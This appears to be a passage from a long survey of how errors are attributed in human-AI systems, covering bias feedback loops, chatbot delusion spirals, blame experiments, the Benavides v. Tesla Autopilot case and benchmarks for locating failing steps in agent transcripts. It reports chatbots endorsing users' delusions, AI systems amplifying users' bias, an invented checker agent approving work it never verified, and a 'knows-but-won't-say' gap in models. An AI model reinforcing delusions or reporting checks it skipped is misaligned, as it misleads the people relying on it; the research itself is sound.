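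In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average raised participants' estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. So an investigator can't rely on asking users whether an AI misled them.

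A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. People chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after looking at a set of images. Fifty of them saw generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. They chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. The choices of another 50 people, who saw abstract patterns instead, did not change significantly. This shows that people can adopt a bias from a system in public use. The experiment did not measure the generator's training pictures, so it can't show how much of that bias was already in them.

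### Dividing the final bias among the stages

For the faces, all the necessary figures exist. The first group had a bias of 3.08 points. The network's was 15.33 points, or 4.98 times as large. By the last 50 sets, later users had adopted about three quarters of it:

3.08 × 4.98 × 0.75 = 11.5 points

The natural next step is to change one factor at a time and see how much of the bias disappears.

| Change | Later users' bias | Reduction |
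|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 points | |
| The training answers have no bias | 0 | 100% |
| The network copies the bias without amplifying it | 2.3 points | 80% |
| Later users adopt nothing | 0 | 100% |

The reductions add up to 280% because the factors multiply, so each gets credit for effects that also needed the others. Another method splits the network's 15.33 points into the 3.08 it received and the 12.25 it added, which assigns 20% of the result to the first group, 80% to the network and nothing to later users. The Shapley value gives about 37% to the first group's training answers, 27% to the network's amplification and 37% to later users' adoption. The first group's share is thus 20%, 37% or 100% depending on the method, and more data would not settle which is right.

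The calculation also assumes that changing one factor would not change the others. The training experiments show that this is false for the amplification, which would have disappeared if the first group had been just as biased but otherwise correct. The 12.25 points that the network "added" could just as reasonably be attributed to the people's inconsistency.

The share of an AI's bias that people adopt also varies. It was only about 8% in the dot experiment, and it can depend on what users already believe. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Suggestions that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than when they chose alone, and suggestions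 that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. But in a test with 191 people, the bias in their choices reached 46% of the bias in the matching suggestions and only 29% of that in the contradicting ones. A system that repeats its users' prejudice may therefore influence them more than one that opposes it equally strongly. Participants could see the suggestions while choosing, so these figures measure agreement with the advice, not lasting learning.

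### "The humans started it"

The bias came from the first group of people, whose answers trained the network. When the network learned from correct answers instead, it had almost no bias. The later users were a different group and had no bias until they used the network. If they were clerks or doctors, it would be misleading to tell them that the machine had only reflected their own prejudice.

An error's origin matters most when someone can fix the error there, or when the loop weakens the error each round. If the loop strengthens the error, the amplification matters more. Suppose the later users' answers trained a new network and the factors stayed the same. Each round would multiply the bias by 4.98 × 0.75, or about 3.7, so a bias of 3.08 points would grow to 11.5 and then 43, close to the maximum of 50. Halving the initial bias would delay this growth by only about half a round. If users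 adopted 15% of the network's bias instead of 75%, each round would multiply the bias by about 0.75, and any initial bias would fade.

This is an extrapolation, because Glickman and Sharot never trained a second network on the later users' answers. The factors would probably change between rounds. People working alone also tended to lose their bias with practice. The first group's "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block of sets to 51.9% in the rest.

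A loop can even produce a false belief when nobody starts with a bias. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of *N* members: one AI and *N* − 1 people who try to estimate the same quantity. Everyone's observations are accurate on average. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence. The group settles on a false value if

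(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to make early errors permanent. Those errors arise by chance, and whether they last depends on the AI's trust in people multiplied by people's trust in the AI. Halving either weight halves the product, so the formula is no basis for calling one side the cause.

Correct training answers would have prevented the bias in the face task, but the researchers had those only because they made the faces. A developer without them could still have noticed that the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time, although only 53% of its training answers were "more sad". Adjusting the network's threshold to match the training answers would have removed the excess and left a bias of about 3 points. Excluding network users' answers from the next training set would have prevented a second round, but would not have helped the people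 the network had already influenced.

Warning users is another option. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who received no warning misclassified 29% of those samples while using the AI and 19% after it was removed. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% and 7%, though the difference between the groups after the AI was removed was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, students who received a general warning still made more errors than students who had no AI, so warnings may weaken the loop without stopping it.

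### Loops with language models

Conversations with chatbots can repeat such a loop thousands of times. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who showed delusional thinking, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient. A language model marked the messages that endorsed a delusion. In the paper's statistical model, each such message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn.

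| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

The person had by far the strongest immediate effect, but it faded quickly. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the strongest. So the person may have started a sudden rise in delusional talk, while the chatbot's consistency with itself helps explain why the talk continued.

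The model fitted the data much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the person. This is evidence of a two-way loop, but not proof. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that something outside the chat could have affected the person and produced the same pattern. An experiment could settle this, but it would be unethical to encourage delusions on purpose. The sample is also unusual. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that the participants had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many came from a support group, and the study excluded logs without signs of delusion. The figures therefore don't measure how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

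A milder loop may be changing how people speak. Chatbots overuse words such as "delve", which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) links to training on human feedback. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words of unscripted podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Words that chatbots overuse became more common overall, while their synonyms showed no significant change. The preferences of the people who gave the feedback may thus have reached speakers through the model, much as the first group's bias reached later users. But the study had no comparison group of speakers without chatbots, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the change would have happened anyway.

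Evidence from other public data is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT began to narrow faster when new versions arrived, as their hypothesis predicts. But over the whole year, that range narrowed among users of GPT-4 and widened among users of GPT-3.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the study found no significant effect of the models after accounting for movement towards the truth. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Human errors already resembled the models' across five subject areas before the launch, which suggests that the models' errors came from people.

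Unlike the people judging faces, the forecasters could read the news, take their time and eventually learn the outcome. Those judging faces had half a second and then saw the AI's opinion on every set. A moderator who makes hundreds of quick judgements a day with an AI's verdict on each is closer to the face experiment, while a doctor who later receives a laboratory result is closer to the forecasters. Even for the moderator, applying the 75% adoption rate would be a guess, because Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts.

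## A naval command game and a shared car: how people assign blame

After most joint errors, the people involved decide what went wrong without an experiment or a causal model, then change what they do next. If someone gets hurt, a jury may have to divide the fault between a person and a company. Researchers can test how accurate such judgments are about the cause by studying failures they set up themselves.

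### A commander with two AI advisers

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), people commanded one side in a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, an AI called DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and another called OffenseAI how many to send to attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. A player's aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch, so anyone who launched all five at once could have none left for later.

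The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games. The screen showed both sides' running scores and then a final score, which was shown as zero if it was negative. Nothing showed the players which of their decisions had helped or hurt.

Parakh and Feigh could compare all the games, and they found that players did best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time. DefenseAI's strategy was to send several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI's strategy was to attack early, but the timing of attacks made less difference. A player who had followed both advisers and lost therefore had more to gain from overruling DefenseAI than OffenseAI.

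Players reacted more strongly to losing than to winning. After a displayed score of zero, those who had used the riskiest strategy, or the one DefenseAI favoured, changed strategy more often than those who had played most cautiously (p = 0.045 and p = 0.011). Players shifted further towards caution after heavy defeats than after clear wins (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant when the results were closer (p = 0.135). Among players who kept the same defence from one game to the next, changes in attack timing depended on the previous result (p = 0.002). Early attackers often switched to attacking late after a bad game but seldom after a good one.

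Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decision had caused the loss, and so corrected the attack when they should have corrected the defence. This may be right, but the evidence is thin. Their published coefficients and standard errors correspond to these numbers of transitions between games:

| Previous game | Transitions from early attack | Transitions from late attack |
|---|---|---|
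| Bad | 11 | 2 |
| Good | 4 | 10 |

These are counts, and the paper describes no adjustment for how many players had attacked early or late. If most of the losing players had attacked early, as OffenseAI advised, more players would switch away from an early attack even if early and late attackers were equally likely to switch. The comparison also can't show that players changed their attack *instead of* their defence, because it includes only players who kept their defence. A second analysis allowed some changes in defence and gave a similar result (p = 0.005), but neither analysis compares how often players changed their attack with how often they changed their defence.

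The larger problem is that Parakh and Feigh inferred what players believed from what they did. Attack and defence drew on the same five aircraft. A player who thought the defence had been too weak might delay the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, which is the explanation Parakh and Feigh suggest. That player would have correctly blamed the defence and then chosen a poor remedy. After each game, players also reported whether either adviser had made a completely wrong suggestion. Their answers might show whom they blamed, but the paper does not analyse them.

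Players also had fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games but poorly trained ones in the easy games. Better advisers therefore tended to come with worse scores, so even a careful player could have misjudged which advisers to trust. No game combined a fully trained adviser with a weak enemy, so the study can't separate the effect of the adviser's training from that of the enemy's strength.

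So the study offers some evidence that players often failed to fix what mattered most, but little about which adviser they blamed. Parakh and Feigh also cite work by Brailsford and colleagues, who found that people tend to share responsibility for good outcomes but blame bad ones on either the human or the AI alone. This habit would mislead people whenever an error required faults by both the human and the AI.

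### A car with two drivers

People outside the team have no performance of their own to defend, and researchers can control exactly what they see. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people simulated trips in which a human, Jane, and an AI share a car. The two must cross a grid of streets to reach Jane's workplace before time runs out.

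Jane knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows which traffic spots are congested. Neither knows about an accident until the car is next to it. Either Jane or the AI starts driving, and at a random moment the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, which Jane decides. Participants watched 16 trips, all of which failed, and after each one they rated Jane's responsibility and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100.

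The model predicts Jane's rating from two quantities. *E* is how strongly an observer would have expected her to make the other decision, given what she knew. *S* is the probability that the other decision would have got them to work on time. The prediction is

responsibility = α₁ + α₂*E* + α₃*S* + α₄*ES*

where the four α's are weights that Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated from the ratings. To calculate *E*, they assume that Jane usually picks the driver she thinks likelier to succeed. Suppose she thinks they have an 80% chance of arriving on time if the AI drives and a 30% chance if she does. With the settings in the paper, she would hand over the wheel 98% of the time, so if she keeps it, *E* is 0.98. If she thought the chances were 60% and 50%, *E* would be only 0.69.

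The trips came in eight pairs designed to isolate *S*. Both trips in a pair had the same route, decisions and late arrival. They differed only in whether certain spots were congested, which determined whether the trip would have succeeded had Jane decided differently. By the "but for" test, her decision caused the failure in one trip of each pair but not in the other. Yet participants rated her only about 6.5 points more responsible in the trips where it did (95% interval −0.75 to 13.78). Some participants may not have worked out what would have happened if she had decided differently.

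They also held Jane more responsible when her decision was wrong given what she knew at the time, but their average rating of the AI's responsibility was the same either way. The table shows how closely three sets of predictions correlated with the average ratings for each trip, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with Jane's ratings | Correlation with the AI's ratings |
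|---|---|---|
| Time at the wheel | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Time at the wheel and number of obstacles | 0.54 | |
| The researchers' model | 0.83 | 0.64 |

For ratings of Jane, expectation mattered far more than the "but for" question. *E* alone predicted them almost as well as the full model, while *S* alone did worst of the six versions tested. For the AI, the number of steps it had driven was enough to predict the ratings, although they varied little from trip to trip. Time spent driving is a poor measure of causation, because a driver can be on the right road for most of a trip and still make it fail with one wrong turn.

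The averages also hide large differences between participants. Time at the wheel best predicted how 21 of the 50 participants rated Jane's responsibility, while the full model did best for only three. Overall, participants held Jane more responsible than the AI. This may be partly because she always decided who drove, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would judge an AI as leniently if it had the final say.

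### When the human and the machine both make mistakes

An older result suggests that machines get some leniency even when they are clearly at fault. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore do too little to regulate faulty automation.

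A newer paper, *Who's to Blame?* by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found no such leniency in a different setting. It reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, people blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had followed one, and this difference was no smaller for machines than for humans. The human and the machine in these stories each acted autonomously. In a shared car, people may expect the human to supervise the machine, and so blame the human both for the human's own mistake and for not catching the machine's. This would reconcile the two results, but nobody has established it.

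Blame can also depend on features of a teammate that have little to do with what caused the error. Gall and Stanton had 31 people play an air-traffic game with an artificial teammate, and reported the result in the title of their paper, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*. A low rank might be a fair reason to expect less of a teammate, but looking human does not change what the teammate did.

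In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. People sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it or no AI had been used. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in every version, and the AI's flag changed only what the radiologist had reason to suspect.

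Blaming someone more for ignoring a warning is reasonable. But a radiologist who expects this has a motive to accept the AI's findings even when she believes they are wrong. Fear of being sued over a missed repair could then lead to induced errors.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a jury in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida had to divide the fault for a real crash between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the evidence before trial.

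On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

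The evidence against McGee came largely from his own statements. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet and nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had also known that noticing stop signs was his job, not the car's. The parties agreed that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to prevent the crash.

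The evidence against Tesla showed that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alert. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software allowed it on this road. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver is not paying attention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park, and set off again with Autopilot back on. Tesla had records of this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

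Much of the dispute was about counterfactuals. The plaintiffs' experts argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, and one of them, Mary Cummings, thought restrictions Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended him from using Autopilot that day. But both experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without it. The parties also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019.

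Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the claims but let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Stempel (2025) reported that she found enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. His expectation was relevant to causation as well as blame, because if Tesla's design led him to trust the car and that trust led him to look away, the design helped cause the collision.

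According to Marquette Law School (2025), the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, and Tesla has to pay 33% of that. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The table combines figures from Tesla's motion and from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

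| | Jury's valuation | Amount Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

McGee was not a defendant in this trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025). He was assigned most of the fault, as the idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest, but Tesla was ordered to pay very large damages.

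Tesla's 33% share of the blame determined less than a fifth of that bill. If the jury had put the share at 20%, the company would have owed about $226 million, only 7% less. Punitive damages depend on how badly the jury thinks a company behaved, which may include its behavior after the accident. Cummings, a witness for the plaintiffs, said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data from the car. Tesla, which attached the podcast to its motion, denies a cover-up, says the judge had rejected the accusation of bad faith, and argues that the evidence prejudiced the jury. Cummings could only guess at the jury's reasons, but if she is right, most of the award was punishment for conduct after the crash, which cannot have caused it.

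Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak if it rests only on the percentages of fault, since a party can behave outrageously and still contribute less to a crash than someone else. Tesla argues more convincingly that Florida law allows punitive damages only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter. It cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

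The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit applied to the compensation Tesla actually owes, each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to Tesla would cost the company about $5.2 million, compared with $1.3 million now. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

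### What these judgments measure

No crash test could confirm the jury's finding that Tesla was 33% responsible. Suppose McGee would have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable. Then the crash needed both his inattention and Tesla's decision to let him use the system there, and the formal measure of responsibility in the causal-model case gives each a degree of 1. If he would instead have reached for his phone in any car and crashed anyway, Tesla's decision made no difference. A juror who believed the first account could still have chosen 33% because McGee had more control in the final seconds, and a juror who was unsure between the two accounts could have accepted it as a compromise. We therefore cannot tell from the verdict which account the jury believed.

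Requiring shares to add up to 100% hides more of what jurors think. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, asked students to rate the responsibility of operators, developers and AI for failures of automation. The ratings added up to more than 100%, which Schoenherr and Thomson take as a sign that the students were not wholly rational. But if an accident would not have happened without both parties' faults, it makes sense to hold each party fully responsible. The students' ratings may describe such accidents more accurately than a verdict form allows.

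Judgments of blame are therefore weak evidence of what caused an error. Participants in the shared-car study barely distinguished a decision that changed the outcome from one that did not, but they responded strongly to whether the decision was sensible given what Jane knew. The mock jurors judged the same missed diagnosis differently depending on whether the radiologist had received a warning. Neither group was necessarily wrong, because blame properly depends on knowledge and control as well as causation.

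For the same reason, the judgments are good evidence of how people will assign blame. A company could reasonably expect a jury to count 23 recorded strikeouts against it, even if locking the driver out would not have prevented the crash. The exact share of blame is harder to predict because individuals weigh these considerations so differently. A company deciding whether to change the lockout or the braking would learn more from testing each change separately, with drivers who don't know which version they have.

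## Failed agent transcripts: can software find the step that went wrong?

A company that runs AI agents may have hundreds of failures to explain. Jiang, Ran and colleagues report in *ASCon* (2026) that an expert can need from several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose one. Researchers have therefore tried to get software, usually a language model, to read the transcript of a failed run and name the party and the step responsible.

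In an invented transcript, a team of AI agents books coaches for a teacher's school trip of 130 people. The hire firm's coaches have 53 seats each, so she needs three.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher | Asks for enough coaches for 130 people from a particular firm |
| 2 | Planner | Assigns the work, and tells the checker to compare the number of seats with the firm's website |
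| 3 | Searcher | Opens the website and reports 70 seats, the figure for a double-decker that the firm no longer hires out |
| 4 | Calculator | Divides 130 by 70 and recommends two coaches |
| 5 | Checker | Approves this without opening the website |
| 6 | Teacher | Sees "two coaches, 70 seats each" and approves, although the firm's brochure on her desk gives 53 |
| 7 | Booker | Makes a booking that allows no changes |

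Two coaches arrive with 106 seats, and 24 people stay behind. The searcher, the checker and the teacher each made a mistake, and the trip would have gone well if any one of them had avoided theirs. The program has to name just one party and one step.

### The Who&When benchmark and the scores since

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether software can find the agent and the step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that need web searches and several steps of reasoning. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of agents with fixed roles, and average about 29 steps. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, and average about nine steps. Experts discussed the failures over several rounds until they agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. A program's answer counts as right only if it matches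 theirs.

Programs are marked against consensus answers, which don't show how much the experts disagreed at first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the initial agreement for its benchmark of 220 failed runs, TraceElephant. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the annotators' first answers scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

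In the first tests on Who&When, language models named the right agent in just over half of the cases but the right step in only about 13%. On the short transcripts, they were no better than guessing at finding the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that three early ways of prompting a model found the right step 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 19% for random choice.

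Scores rose a good deal in 2026. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Method | Long transcripts: agent | Long: step | Short transcripts: agent | Short: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Early prompting, whole transcript at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Liao and colleagues' method, using GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompting | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
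| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompting | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They cover only 28 long and 63 short transcripts, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those in the other rows. The 39.3% is 11 right answers out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The comparison between specialised methods also depends on small numbers, since Liao and colleagues beat the previous best method on the long transcripts by only two transcripts.

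Still, simple prompting of a newer model seems to do about as well as an elaborate procedure built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Accuracy did not rise consistently with size among the seven small models that Zheng and colleagues tested, and they conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem. But on long transcripts, the best of those seven found the right step 10.7% of the time, while five commercial models found it 25% to 39% of the time.

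Programs trained on one collection of failures can also do badly on another. Jiang and colleagues' model found the right step in 63.3% of transcripts similar to its training data, but in only 20.1% of those in Who&When. Giving its scores to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro along with the transcript still raised DeepSeek's accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

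The task is difficult partly because researchers do not agree on what the program should find. Liao and colleagues follow Who&When in defining the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which could be called the *correction rule*. Chen and colleagues use a *point-of-no-return rule*, under which the decisive step is the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also looks for the point at which failure became inevitable.

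On the coach transcript, the correction rule picks step 3. If the searcher had reported 53 seats, the calculator would have recommended three coaches. Correcting step 5 or step 6 would also have saved the trip, so all three steps are "but for" causes, and the rule picks the earliest. Picking the earliest is a tie-breaking convention and doesn't show that the searcher's mistake contributed more than the others.

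Under the point-of-no-return rule, the decisive step is the teacher's approval at step 6, because only the booker is left after that and it has no information about seats. The earlier mistakes are not decisive, because the checker could still have caught the searcher's and the teacher could still have objected after the checker's. An annotator who may name only agents, and who takes the teacher's approval as given, would choose the checker instead. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which they hold a verifier responsible for failing to catch a fact that another agent invented two steps earlier.

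Taken literally, this rule would often choose a very late step. Language models act partly at random, so there is a small chance that the booker would reopen the website on its own and notice the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a chance of recovery only if some component had the job of providing it. This is sensible, but it makes the label depend on which component had which duty as well as on what would have happened. An investigator who wanted to keep cause apart from blame would have to separate these two factors.

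The "ground truth" in these benchmarks therefore depends on the rule used to define it. A program that applied the correction rule perfectly would be marked wrong on the coach transcript in a benchmark that used the other rule. Both answers are useful for repairs, because a better searcher would prevent this mistake and a better checker would also catch mistakes by other agents.

Sometimes no single correction would have prevented the failure. The carpenter's loan application, for example, contained two faults, each enough to cause a refusal. The correction rule identifies no step in such cases. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This helps when an answer can be partly right, but it doesn't help with the loan, because correcting either fault alone would still leave the application refused.

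Two other papers get labels differently. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has annotators mark every agent's action as right or wrong and describe what the agent should have done. In the coach transcript, the searcher and the checker would each have an action marked wrong, so nobody would have to choose between them. *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting a fault, which gives 12,326 failed runs where the researchers know what they changed. This removes much of the guesswork about causes, but researchers still have to choose a rule for assigning the label. If they had planted the 70 seats at step 3, their label would be step 3, even though the checker's job was to catch the error.

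### Following an error through the transcript

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, tries to separate the step that introduced an error from the later steps that only passed it on. It uses a language model at most stages:

1. It works out from the user's request what a successful result would look like, then finds the step where the failure became visible. For the coaches, this is the booking.
2. It turns the transcript into a graph, with an arrow wherever one step used information from another. The number 70 gives an arrow from the searcher to the calculator.
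3. It follows the arrows back from the failure to collect every step that fed into it. Then it goes forward through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or was put right. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. It keeps at most two suspects from the arrows and two from the loops. A step that merely repeats an earlier error is not a suspect, so the calculator drops out. The checker might stay in, because approving a plan is a decision with consequences of its own.
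5. For each suspect, the language model judges whether a minimal repair would have saved the task. If several would, it applies rules about responsibility, such as the difference between making a plan and carrying it out.

When Liao and colleagues removed the search along the arrows, accuracy at identifying the step that went wrong fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on long transcripts. Removing the search for loops made little difference on long transcripts but reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3% on short ones.

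The last stage is the weak point because EMFA does not run the repaired version. Instead, a language model predicts what other language models would have done. Liao and colleagues defend this as consistent with Who&When, whose experts also relied on judgment. But EMFA and the experts could agree and both be wrong about what a repair would have achieved.

### Looking inside the judging model

Zheng and colleagues ask whether a model that gives the wrong step might nevertheless contain the information needed to find the right one. As a language model reads a transcript, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers take the list *x* at the end of each step and train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to give that step a score:

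*s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from transcripts in which the decisive step is known. On a new transcript, the method picks the highest-scoring step.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. Alibaba's Qwen 7B found the right step in at most 14.3% of short transcripts when asked, but a probe on its internal numbers found it in 47.6%. On long transcripts the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

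They then tried to use this information to change the model's answer. On the training transcripts, they identified two kinds of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on at each point. The attention of "locator" heads tended to fall on the decisive step, and "writer" heads had the most influence on the model's answer. For a new transcript, the researchers choose a step by a vote among the locator heads, then add a signal for that step to the output of the writer heads. This method, which they call *grafting*, raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on short transcripts and to 10.7% on long ones.

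These results do not establish that the model "knows" the answer. The probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so some of the gap between them may reflect what the probe learned about the labels. Chen and colleagues found that decisive steps in Magentic-One's runs cluster near the start, and they found similar patterns in Who&When. A classifier that saw only a step's position and the agent's name might therefore do fairly well, and comparing it with the probe would show how much the model's internal numbers add. Grafting also requires access to the inside of the model, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

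### What fuller traces add

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. In the coach example, such a log would contain the searcher's report of 70 seats but perhaps not the page it had read. If the page listed both vehicles, the searcher misread it, which is a model error. If the page was out of date and gave only 70, the searcher reported it correctly and the checker would have found the same wrong number there, so the error came from a shared assumption. The log would look the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues judge that developers using such logs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

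TraceElephant also records each agent's inputs, along with background information such as the agents' instructions and the design of the system. Chen and colleagues had a program look for the decisive step with different parts of this record:

| What the program could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and background | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
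| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything, plus partial reruns | 67% | 33% |

Inputs and background together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because seeing an agent's inputs helps most when one also knows its job.

The reruns added little. For up to three suspected steps, the program repeated the run with a changed input and checked whether the mistake went away within the next three steps. It did not continue the reruns to the end, so it could not establish whether the task would have succeeded, which both definitions require.

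In all these tests the program also had the correct answer to the task or, for programming tasks, information on whether the code had passed its tests. Without this information, its accuracy at finding the decisive step fell from 30% to 26%. In Magentic-One's runs, the program located 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a transcript but only 8% of those in the first third, perhaps because the effects of an early planning mistake appear only much later.

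### The missing suspect

So far, the software has had only AI agents to choose from when assigning blame. In Who&When, this is partly because the user asks a question and then does little or nothing more. Jiang and colleagues' model includes the user's request in the context, but it can blame only an agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. This is reasonable for a study of agents, but a program tested only on the other 88 never has to recognise a failure that an agent didn't cause, and may blame an agent every time.

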